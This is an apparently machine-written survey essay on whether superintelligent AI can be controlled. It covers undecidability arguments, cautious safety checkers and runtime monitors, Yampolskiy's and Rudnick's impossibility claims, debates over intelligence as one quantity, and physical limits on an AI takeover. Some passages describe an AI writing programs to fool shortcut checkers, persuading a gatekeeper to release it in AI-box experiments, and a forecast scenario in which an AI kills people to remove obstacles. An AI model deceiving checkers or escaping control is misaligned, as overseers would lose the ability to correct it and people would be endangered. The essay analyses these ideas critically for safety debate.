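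Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and the whole world as its input. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could work through any program by hand, but that this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. CSER still expects complex AI systems to be hard to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

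A checker can also avoid dangerous mistakes by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out this cautious kind, which never lets a harmful program through but rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which admits small extension programs into the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case people would have to accept a small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but with a cautious checker all of those errors can be false alarms.

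Cautious checkers reject some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens on simple models of programs. A crude rule that rejected any model containing the forbidden operation, even in a part it would never reach, accepted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five. Better methods decided whether a program was safe for 98% of about 480,000 very short programs, without a mistake. But no reliable checker can accept every safe program, because someone can always write a program that performs the forbidden operation if the checker approves it and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker will never approve this program, so it rejects a program that is safe because it never performs the forbidden operation.

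Real computers have limited memory, and their owners can limit how long a program runs, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. Checking what their programs will do can still be impractical. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some of them, about as long as running them would take. Without a time limit, a machine with *m* bits of memory can pass through up to 2^*m* states before it must repeat one, and for a few hundred bits that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

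The hard cases are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Only 1.6% of the 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle generated were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every violation among the programs whose behaviour could be established. But Pérez-Acle also wrote programs to defeat seven particular checkers that took shortcuts, and every program succeeded. An AI that wanted to deceive a checker would be much better than chance at writing such programs, so intelligence does matter here. But even that AI could not get one past a checker that demands a valid proof of safety.

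People can also control a program without predicting what it will do. A monitor can let the program run and block a forbidden operation when the program attempts it. This works well if the operation is easy to recognise, such as opening a safe. Harm to people is usually harder to recognise, since a computer sends a manipulative email in the same way as a helpful one. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a single labelled command. In practice, deciding what counts as harm may be a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

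### Whether anyone could recognise a safe or intelligent machine

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result. By Rice's theorem, if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues treat displaying superintelligence as such a property, and infer that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived.

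Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this. Rice's theorem covers which output a machine gives for each input, but not how it produces that output. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on how the output is produced. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, its answers might have been just as good, but people would have thought it less intelligent. Similarly, two machines might give the same official output, but one of them writes a secret into its memory and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could learn the secret, so only the other machine is properly contained.

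Fox's argument removes one reason to think that nobody could test all machines for these traits, but it doesn't provide a test. Fox proves that some traits concerning how a machine works are undecidable too, and agrees that Rice's theorem applies if "contained" only means never producing a harmful output, which is roughly what Alfonseca and colleagues meant.

Fox also cites five experiments as a separate reason to expect that containment is undecidable. In each, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked to a human gatekeeper by text. The gatekeeper let him out in three. These results are evidence that people are easy to persuade, which matters for control, but they are not evidence about what a program can compute.

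Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment. They conclude that developers should build alignment in from the start by combining parts already proved aligned, and should require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describes a filter that compares each output with a formal statement of what people want and replaces any output that fails with a harmless default. A single pass through a typical neural network always finishes, so the filter always has something to check. An agent runs the network in a loop that may never end, so the designers would have to add a counter that stops it. Melo and colleagues regard writing the formal statement of what people want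 as the main practical difficulty.

The same mathematics limits both AI systems and the people who check them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no program can decide, for every proposed change to an AI, whether the change would be an improvement. If theorems like this made control impossible in practice, they would make self-improvement impossible too. Yet developers improve AI systems all the time by testing particular changes.

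*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that students use Rice's theorem to examine claims about real products. A company that promised to verify the alignment of every possible AI would be promising something impossible.

### Uncontrollable by definition

Other writers think the word "superintelligence" itself implies that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes one who says that people could not control superintelligences because "by definition, they are smarter than us". Rudnick (2019) develops this idea into a ten-step argument in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*. Its main premises are that a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and that anything that limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. Rudnick concludes that no human can limit a superintelligence in any possible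 world.

The second claim is not part of any usual definition of superintelligence, yet the whole argument depends on it. Rudnick considers a counterexample from nature, in which a fungus controls a more intelligent organism, an ant. The fungus takes over the ant's muscles and makes it climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where the fungus can spread. Rudnick replies that the claim concerns only superintelligences, and ants aren't superintelligent. This answers the example but doesn't explain why superintelligences would be different. Rudnick suggests that there may be a threshold beyond which only intelligence can limit a mind, but admits that the answer is unknown.

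Rudnick also compares control to a chess match against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person. The argument is that only skill at chess matters in a fair game, and only general intelligence would matter in the real world, where the only rules are the laws of physics. But chess is designed to give both players equal resources. A person could beat AlphaZero by starting with a large enough advantage in pieces, and people would choose a superintelligence's hardware, training and connections to the world before any contest began. They might still lose, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee it.

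Rudnick considers two further objections to the argument. Developers might give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and it might then protect that goal from change. Or a superintelligence might agree to the limits people ask for. Rudnick replies that neither would be "significant" control, which must last as long as the AI does, because a cosmic ray might alter the AI's goals and the AI could withdraw its consent. Rudnick allows that an even more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, but that machine couldn't rule out cosmic rays either. The argument reaches its conclusion only by defining control so strictly that nobody could have it over anything.

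### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy begins with the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they spend much effort on it, but he found no proof, or even rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes success for granted. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. For most of history, nobody could have proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

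Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, rejects the conclusion that safe AI is impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that this is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky would feel relaxed about solving the problem eventually if there were 200 years to do it and no penalty for failure. Christiano argues that early failures are little evidence of how hard a problem is, because researchers usually solve a clearly stated algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that it has no solution. The AI researchers Everitt and Hutter concede that people may be almost unable to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but note that its designers choose its goals.

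Yampolskiy also argues that people can't have both control over an AI and safety. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over when it is safe to do so. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and finds a rest stop. Under "delegated" control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy's reasoning is that people may give foolish or malicious orders if they keep control, and that they lose control if they let the AI decide instead.

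This is a trade-off, but the car example shows that there are intermediate positions. A passenger whose car waits for a safe place to stop gives up very little control. Any powerful tool can do damage if misused, and people don't usually say that a surgeon has no control over a scalpel just because the surgeon might misuse it.

*Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a summary of Yampolskiy's case, adds an argument against explicit control. The argument is modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a self-referring statement. The order "disobey this order" illustrates the problem, because obeying it means disobeying it, and vice versa. No person could carry it out either. The example shows that no machine can follow every possible instruction, but people could still correct such a machine or switch it off.

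Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake, because "there is no such thing as partial safety". The first claim is easy to accept, since no aircraft or power station is completely safe either. The second confuses an outcome with its probability. Although extinction is all or nothing, its probability can be higher or lower, and reducing that probability from one in ten to one in a million would make an enormous difference. In comments reported by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca asks whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but societies manage without that kind of control.

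Yampolskiy quotes an argument that would apply even if developers had proved a particular AI safe. Somebody could copy the program, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. The original proof would still be correct, but it would not cover the altered version. The argument assumes that somebody can obtain the program and the computers to run it, which people can try to prevent.

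## The objection that intelligence is many abilities and not one quantity

Rudnick's attempted proof compares how intelligent two minds are overall. Several critics of the case for fearing superintelligence think this comparison is impossible, because intelligence consists of many abilities and there is no correct way to add them up. Some conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, while others deny only that a single number can express it.

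### Intelligence as a mechanism

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), includes an essay in which Pinker sets out his version of the objection. Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". For Pinker, using information means carrying out computations that reflect the laws governing the world: logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.

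This definition makes every judgement of intelligence relative to a goal and an environment. In Pinker's basketball example, a strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that AI will therefore bring "just better and better gadgets" and never an all-powerful superintelligence. People who want the best possible self-driving car have no reason to care whether it could also babysit.

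Pinker accepts the general factor, *g*, as a real feature of human test scores. It sums up many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed at which neurons transmit signals. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful figure for a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. The commentator Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that hearing so many bad objections to *g* may have misled people into picturing intelligence as a line that runs across species and on to machines.

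The comparison with horsepower supports both sides. Horsepower is not a mechanism, but buyers can compare cars by it, and engineers have raised it far beyond the power of any horse. Intelligence could likewise be a useful quantity, and one that can grow, even if it isn't a mechanism. But a car with a thousand horsepower can't jump a fence, as a horse can, so finding out what a machine can do requires examining the machine as well as its horsepower.

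Pinker's conclusion about gadgets doesn't follow from the definition alone. The definition implies countless combinations of goal and environment, but it doesn't limit how many of them one mechanism can handle. The language models of late 2026 handle a great many, whereas a self-driving car handles few.

### Many dimensions and no ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, goes further than Pinker. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly thinks that Bostrom and others picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius further up and a superintelligence at the loud end.

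Kelly compares this picture to the old idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. The ancestors of every living species have reproduced successfully for some three billion years, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. If intelligence were a ladder, scientists should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla on it, but Kelly says they have no measure that does this. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any human, but its mind is much more limited in other ways.

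Machines fit the same pattern. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a search engine holds more text than anyone could memorise. Kelly expects engineers to invent ways of thinking not found in nature, as they invented the propeller and the fixed wing instead of copying how birds flap. The results would be "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it. One might be a slow mind with a vast memory, and another might be useful only for improving one particular person's thinking.

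Kelly also predicts that no single system will do everything better than people do. In engineering, a design cannot be the best in every respect, so a general-purpose tool does each job worse than a tool specialised for it. After two centuries of industrial machinery, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although different machines can outrun, outlift and outcut any human.

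This is a good argument against a system that is the best possible at everything, but a weaker one against superintelligence, which only has to outperform people. Kelly himself says that human minds are not general-purpose either. They evolved to keep one species alive and are a small part of the range of possible minds. A machine could be worse than specialised programs at chess and translation and still be better than people at both. It could also use those programs itself.

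The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more precise objection in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom describes an intelligence explosion with an equation in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Davis objected that this treats intelligence as a single number with no upper limit, and argued that the expectation of a quick jump from human level to far beyond it depends on this simplification.

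Suppose an AI becomes much better at designing chips but no better at running the factories that make them. Its progress in design will speed up further progress only until the factories become the bottleneck. Bostrom's equation has only one quantity, so no ability can fall behind another. Davis's objection therefore counts against a sudden explosion, but much less against a loss of control that takes decades, because the lagging abilities would have time to catch up.

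### Why the weights matter

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of Kelly's argument. They call the single-scale view of intelligence the "linear model" and point out that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence rely on it, because a graph of intelligence against time needs a single quantity on the vertical axis.

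According to this objection, measuring intelligence on a single axis would require someone to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, test a system on every type, and combine the results into a total. One reasonable method might give the system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable method might give it a very different score. Some outcomes would depend entirely on choices that nobody could justify.

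The invented scores below show how this works.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Vision | Average with equal weights | Average with vision counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 88 | 60 | 20 | 56 | 47 |
| System B | 96 | 80 | 64 | 80 | 76 |

System A is more intelligent than the typical person by one average and less intelligent by the other. Choosing between the averages requires deciding how much vision matters. System B does better than the typical person at all three tasks, so its average is higher however the tasks are weighted.

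Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right that many comparisons between people and machines are arbitrary, but Kelly is wrong that "smarter than humans" can never mean anything. It has a clear meaning for a system like B, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes roughly that kind of system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely ever to be built. They expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as AI works differently from the human brain, even if machines become extremely good at most of what professors and graduate students take pride in.

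They also doubt that human ability is a sensible standard for general intelligence. People once regarded chess as a peak of human intellect, but stopped when machines mastered it. Apes can presumably think about a wide range of problems, and their inability to spell doesn't count against that. Achievement also depends on the environment. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply will achieve nothing, but a person would do no better at the bottom of the sea. High IQ scores don't solve the problem. In people, they may go along with other abilities, but language models already score above the human average without having all of those abilities.

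A single number for intelligence leaves out more information when different abilities rise and fall less closely together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that it discards a huge amount if the abilities hardly move together at all. The weight given to each ability would hardly matter if mathematics, persuasion and vision always improved in step.

### Crane's objection to the concept

Crane's argument would apply even if all abilities did rise together. In the interview with Arnold, Crane says intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, because it is an evaluative concept. Someone who thinks unintelligently is still thinking. Crane thinks AI researchers who hope to find out what intelligence is in general and then program it into a computer are looking for something that doesn't exist.

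Crane gives the example of a person who is poor at mathematics and logic but has a sharp understanding of other people's motives. It is natural to call this emotional intelligence, but whether someone has it depends on the situation and on who is judging. Psychologists who reserve the word "intelligence" for performance on IQ tests have chosen a narrow definition rather than discovered a fact about intelligence.

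Crane's account of how people use the word "intelligence" is reasonable, but it has limited consequences for AI. Crane accepts that there are real questions about which cognitive capacities people have. There are such questions about machines too. Whether a system can find a flaw in a bank's software is a question of fact, regardless of whether we call the system intelligent. Crane's argument undermines claims about a general essence of intelligence that could be distilled and increased. It has little force against claims about particular capacities, although the people who make those claims often use "intelligence" as shorthand.

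### Strange intelligence and odd mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the scale with a comparison to human thinking. A mind has "familiar intelligence" to the extent that it thinks as people do, and "strange intelligence" to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. But even an octopus has to find food and a mate, whereas an AI has no such needs and no evolutionary history. They call AI the strangest intelligence people have yet met, and expect it to combine brilliance with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single subject.

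Researchers use adversarial testing to find inputs that cause such errors. In a well-known kind of test, they alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image-recognition program then mislabels it. The AI researcher Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such programs had not learned the true concepts, and compared what they had learned to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with nothing behind it. The psychologist Gary Marcus has used similar examples to argue that this kind of AI is superficial.

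Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this conclusion assumes that intelligence is a single scale. A program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below human level if intelligence were one quantity, but if intelligence is many abilities, the mistake shows little more than a blind spot. People have blind spots too. They fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

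Experimental evidence also suggests that the programs don't fail at random. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers respond consistently to features of a picture that people can't see. The altered photographs look unchanged to a person, but the features the program relies on have changed. Its method usually works but differs from the human one.

By the same reasoning, neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, shows whether an AI system has broad ability. Sceptics who say that intelligence is many separate abilities therefore can't consistently use the popular argument that a model's failure at a simple puzzle proves it isn't intelligent. Failures across many kinds of task would still be evidence that a system is narrow, and a single failure can matter a great deal if it concerns the job the system has to do, as when a self-driving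 car misreads stop signs.

Pinker largely avoided the inconsistency when he used such failures in 2022. He treated the GPT-3 blunders that Marcus and Davis had been collecting mainly as evidence on whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. He also noted that GPT-3 had needed about half a trillion words of training, equivalent to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become quite good at language in three years. This is evidence that the model is strange, in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, but it is weak evidence about how capable the model or its successors could become. Pinker treated that as a separate, engineering question.

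Strangeness may also make AI harder to oversee. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that the stranger a mind is, the more easily people can miss what it is doing. They also discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning against waiting for AI that resembles a normal human as a sign that superintelligence is coming. A system could be far ahead of people in some areas without ever having seemed roughly human. Anyone who rejects the single scale should therefore not expect a clear milestone at human level.

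### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson answered Pinker's essay in 2022, shortly before taking a year away from quantum computing to work on AI safety theory at OpenAI. He admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, and offered an example instead. Suppose an AI says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year, it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at the height of his powers.

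Such an AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain one neuron at a time. This assumes that thinking is a form of computation, which Aaronson expected Pinker to accept. Aaronson did not think anyone would build AI this way. He needed the example only to show that some possible machine would clearly deserve to be called superintelligent. If so, whether people can build one is an engineering question, not a philosophical one. Aaronson allowed that someone could accept all this and still think such a machine was thousands of years away.

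Aaronson then added simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. They would still have limited power over the physical world, but Aaronson thought they would soon dominate the world's intellectual life, leaving the original humans little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out.

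Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was less impressive in quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. The philosopher Bertrand Russell's plan for world peace was for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to a world government. A faster Einstein or Russell would have produced these ideas in less time, and Pinker doubted that anyone would call that superintelligence.

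This is a fair objection to Einstein as an example, because a fast Einstein who was no better than other people outside physics would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. The objection is weaker against Aaronson's whole group, because each new member can cover a field in which the others are weak. If intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, a computer can run many of them. Russell's plan also offers little reassurance. A machine that was brilliant at logic but recommended nuclear ultimatums would be frightening because its abilities were uneven.

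Pinker next objected that a search that runs a thousand times faster doesn't get much further, because the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates, ten extra symbols multiply it by 1,024, so in a given time the faster searcher could only check theories about ten symbols longer. Scientists succeed because they look in the right places, and Pinker argued that this depends on the quality of their intelligence as well as its speed.

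Aaronson replied in the comments that the example already included this quality. A simulated Einstein would be as good as the real one at finding shortcuts through the possible theories, and also faster. The real Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, without trying every theory of that length. If he needed that time for thinking, a thousandfold increase in speed would cut it to less than four days. Pinker's calculation is correct for a blind search, which nobody had proposed.

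Two of Pinker's other points still hold. Existing AI learns statistical patterns from huge numbers of examples, whereas Einstein worked by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations, so progress in AI was not progress towards Aaronson's machine. Science also has to wait for experiments, which happen at their own speed. Aaronson reasons that if a computer can simulate Einstein at all, a faster one can do so a thousand times faster. Kelly's essay suggests a reason to doubt this, which is that two machines may be able to run the same program in principle and still take wildly different amounts of time. Kelly expects that only something like living tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed. Aaronson's argument leaves room for this, because how fast such a machine could run is an engineering question.

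New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) records that the two men returned to the subject the following month. The example of a sped-up Einstein shows that "superintelligence" can describe something definite, but it does not provide a scale and cannot show how far any real system has come.

### The open letters of 2026

On 26 September 2026, Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate in an open letter, and set out his arguments in writing instead. The first, as Alexander quotes it, is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extend it from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Pinker answers that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation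 and experiment.

The part about omniscience doesn't apply to Bostrom's superintelligence, which has to greatly exceed people but can do so while ignorant of most things. A chess program that beats every human player still can't calculate every possible game.

Alexander's reply of 6 October relies on the claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will at some point pass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect this at any particular level, such as the present one or just below the human one. Kelly had asked in 2017 why the limit of intelligence couldn't already be at the human level. Both are asking the other side for proof. The evidence from particular abilities favours Alexander. Machines have passed people in chess, arithmetic and much else, which would be a strange coincidence if people were near the maximum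 of everything.

Alexander also denies that the argument treats intelligence as a mysterious fluid. Pinker has himself defended the existence of *g* in humans, and Alexander argues that abilities are similarly correlated in animals and AI systems. If he is right about AI, a model that improves at one task will usually improve at others, so general comparisons between models would be useful, though not exact.

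Alexander's first step is sound as long as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, because the comparison is then like the one between systems B and A in the table, where the weights don't matter. The step from better models to models that surpass people is harder to justify. People and language models have very different strengths, so each new model could beat the last at every task, and models could still overtake people at different tasks in different years. They might pass people at mathematics in one year, at persuasion several years later, and at some visual tasks much later or never, so Alexander's "at some point" would not be a single date.

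This weakens a forecast of the year in which AI as a whole will surpass humanity, but it gives less support to the view that superintelligence is a myth. If models keep improving at everything and don't hit a limit, they will eventually resemble system B, whatever order the abilities arrive in. To reject that conclusion, a critic who argues that intelligence has many dimensions must also name an ability that will stop improving while people are still ahead, and explain why.

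Pinker's second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which appeared on 23 November, begins with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people have got in its way. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. The claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 doesn't support the further claims Alexander needs to reach such an estimate, which are about what goals AI will have and what people will be able to stop.

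The two men's practical views are closer than the tone of the letters suggests. According to the subtitle published with Pinker's first letter, the dangers of AI are real. In 2022 he had listed some of them, including mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people by their data, and systems designed to deceive. He also admitted then that neural networks had done things he would not have expected. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire by Robbins (2026) in the novelist's voice, both men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban.

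Robbins's Rand responds to Alexander's fear of a machine "significantly smarter than humans" by asking "Smarter at what?" Alexander can answer without a single scale of intelligence by naming the abilities an AI would need to escape human control. Pinker would then have to argue about each ability separately. An AI that was very bad at babysitting could still be better than any human at breaking into computers.

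## Objections from physics: experiment, prediction and the limits of computing

Several critics, including physicists, argue that greater intelligence would achieve much less than people fear. Even an AI that beat people at every ability it needed to escape their control would still have to learn and act in a physical world, where drug trials take years and cargo ships take weeks to cross an ocean. Critics can make this argument while accepting that intelligence is a single quantity and that superintelligence is possible.

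### Waiting for experiments and supply chains

To find out whether a new drug is safe, someone has to give it to patients and wait. Nobody can work out the answer from the laws of physics alone, and a cleverer researcher may have to wait just as long. Pinker made this point to the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, in Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He concluded that knowledge would be the "rate limiting step" for any runaway AI. Deutsch agreed, and added that an AI would also need experiments to improve its own hardware.

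Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job gains when one part of it speeds up. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time, and an AI thinks *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half for thinking and half for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in 72 minutes, but the experiments still take 50 days, so the project goes only about twice as fast. If thinking is 90% of the work, the experiments take ten days, so the project goes about ten times as fast.

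| Share of the work that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

People who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes use the numbers in the last column to argue that automating half of AI researchers' work would double the speed of progress, automating 90% would multiply it by ten, and automating 99% by a hundred. The Ukrainian article *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs into the physical world", InternetUA, 2026) reports that Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, calls this plainly wrong. McGrew says that even in 2024 the supply of chips for experiments held OpenAI back more than the number of engineers did. He estimates that AI companies get about 35% of the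 discoveries they could from their chips, and that fully automated research might raise this to 90%. That would be a one-time gain of about 2.6 times, which he compares to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3.

McGrew and the people he criticises could use the same formula. They disagree about *p*, because he counts the time experiments spend running on chips and they count only the researchers' work.

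The formula also assumes that the AI needs every experiment in the original plan, but a better scientist might need fewer. If the AI chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the 100-day project would take about 25 days, a speed-up of four rather than two. It could also run experiments at the same time if it had enough equipment.

Some delays are harder to avoid. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot 2026) points out that a factory needs three months to make a chip, even with people barely involved. Freight from China takes three weeks by sea, and he notes that an AI can't make the ship go faster. Paying for air freight would shorten the second delay, but money can't shorten the first. To a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, three months would seem like 250 years, though it could use that time to plan what to do with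 the chip.

Experiments slow progress much more in some fields than in others. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, contrasts software, where a programmer gets detailed error messages within milliseconds, with ordering a protein from a laboratory. Quinn also distinguishes an AI that could design working nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) at the first attempt from one that would need a lot of trial and error. Only the first could surprise people with nanotechnology overnight.

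Mathematics needs hardly any physical experiments, which may help explain why AI has advanced so quickly there. Hacking also needs few. The need for experiments would therefore delay new weapons and machines much more than hacking, which is one of the abilities an AI would most need to escape control.

### Whether the world is like a chessboard

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh accepts that a machine could surpass the best humans, but complains that people who predict extinction write tens of thousands of words about the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. His main example is *AI 2027*, in which the AI kills people to make room for its factories and solar panels.

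Kaveh objects that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. An AI would also have to prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing, which he considers logistically impossible. He thinks forecasters miss these problems because they treat the world like a game of chess, in which a player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing which moves the opponent will make. Kaveh denies that the same confidence is justified in the physical world, so he argues that anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how it would work.

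This is a good reason to doubt a date as early as 2030. It is less reassuring about control, because people could lose control without anyone being killed. An AI would not have to hide its factories if people were building them for ordinary commercial reasons. If people could no longer correct or stop the AI, slow construction would delay its next actions but would not restore their control.

People could study how long the construction would take, but *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found hardly anyone doing so. Its main example is Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AI agents would develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But the prediction lacks an estimate of how hard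 the spacecraft or the nanotechnology would be to build.

Epoch AI suggests estimating how long a given number of AIs, each as good as the best human experts, would need to build a particular technology. If a billion such AIs could build it in a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too, so the estimate doesn't require guessing how a superintelligence thinks. Engineers have made useful estimates of this kind before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there.

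Damon Binder's work on energy is the only public example Epoch AI knows of that makes explicit assumptions about AI. Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times larger after a year. So if an AI ever has that many robots, Kaveh may be right about the slow start but wrong about what follows.

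### What an AI cannot learn by improving itself

Experiments also matter to the argument for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's equation divides effort by difficulty, so intelligence grows exponentially if an AI's effort rises in line with its intelligence *I* and the difficulty stays the same. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks what happens if the difficulty rises too:

growth rate of *I* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*)

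Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are positive constants. When *I* is large, *b* and *d* hardly matter and the growth rate settles at *a*/*c*. Intelligence then rises by the same amount each year instead of multiplying. This would prevent an explosion but not superintelligence, because steady growth has no upper limit.

Benthall expects the difficulty to rise because of what prediction requires. In the standard theory of learning from evidence, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

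P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in. P(*D*|*H*) is how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true, and dividing by P(*D*) makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. An AI can get better at this kind of inference in four ways: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. Benthall argues that accuracy cannot go beyond perfect, that speed cannot exceed what the hardware allows, and that an AI has no intelligent way to improve its prior without evidence. The remaining way is to get better data, which has to come from the outside world.

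Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases with identical symptoms. The odds will remain even, however fast and accurately the doctor calculates, until someone does a test that distinguishes the diseases.

The argument works well against an AI that becomes all-powerful by rewriting its own code in isolation, but it is weaker against real systems. Most interesting problems involve far too many hypotheses for any machine to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so better algorithms can extract more from data people already have. Developers also buy chips and collect data for their models, so the models do not have to improve on their own. Benthall admits that the argument is not decisive, and recommends worrying less about superintelligence and more about who can access and store data. But limiting an AI's access to data and hardware would also be a way to control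 it, so people who fear superintelligence have reason to support this too.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

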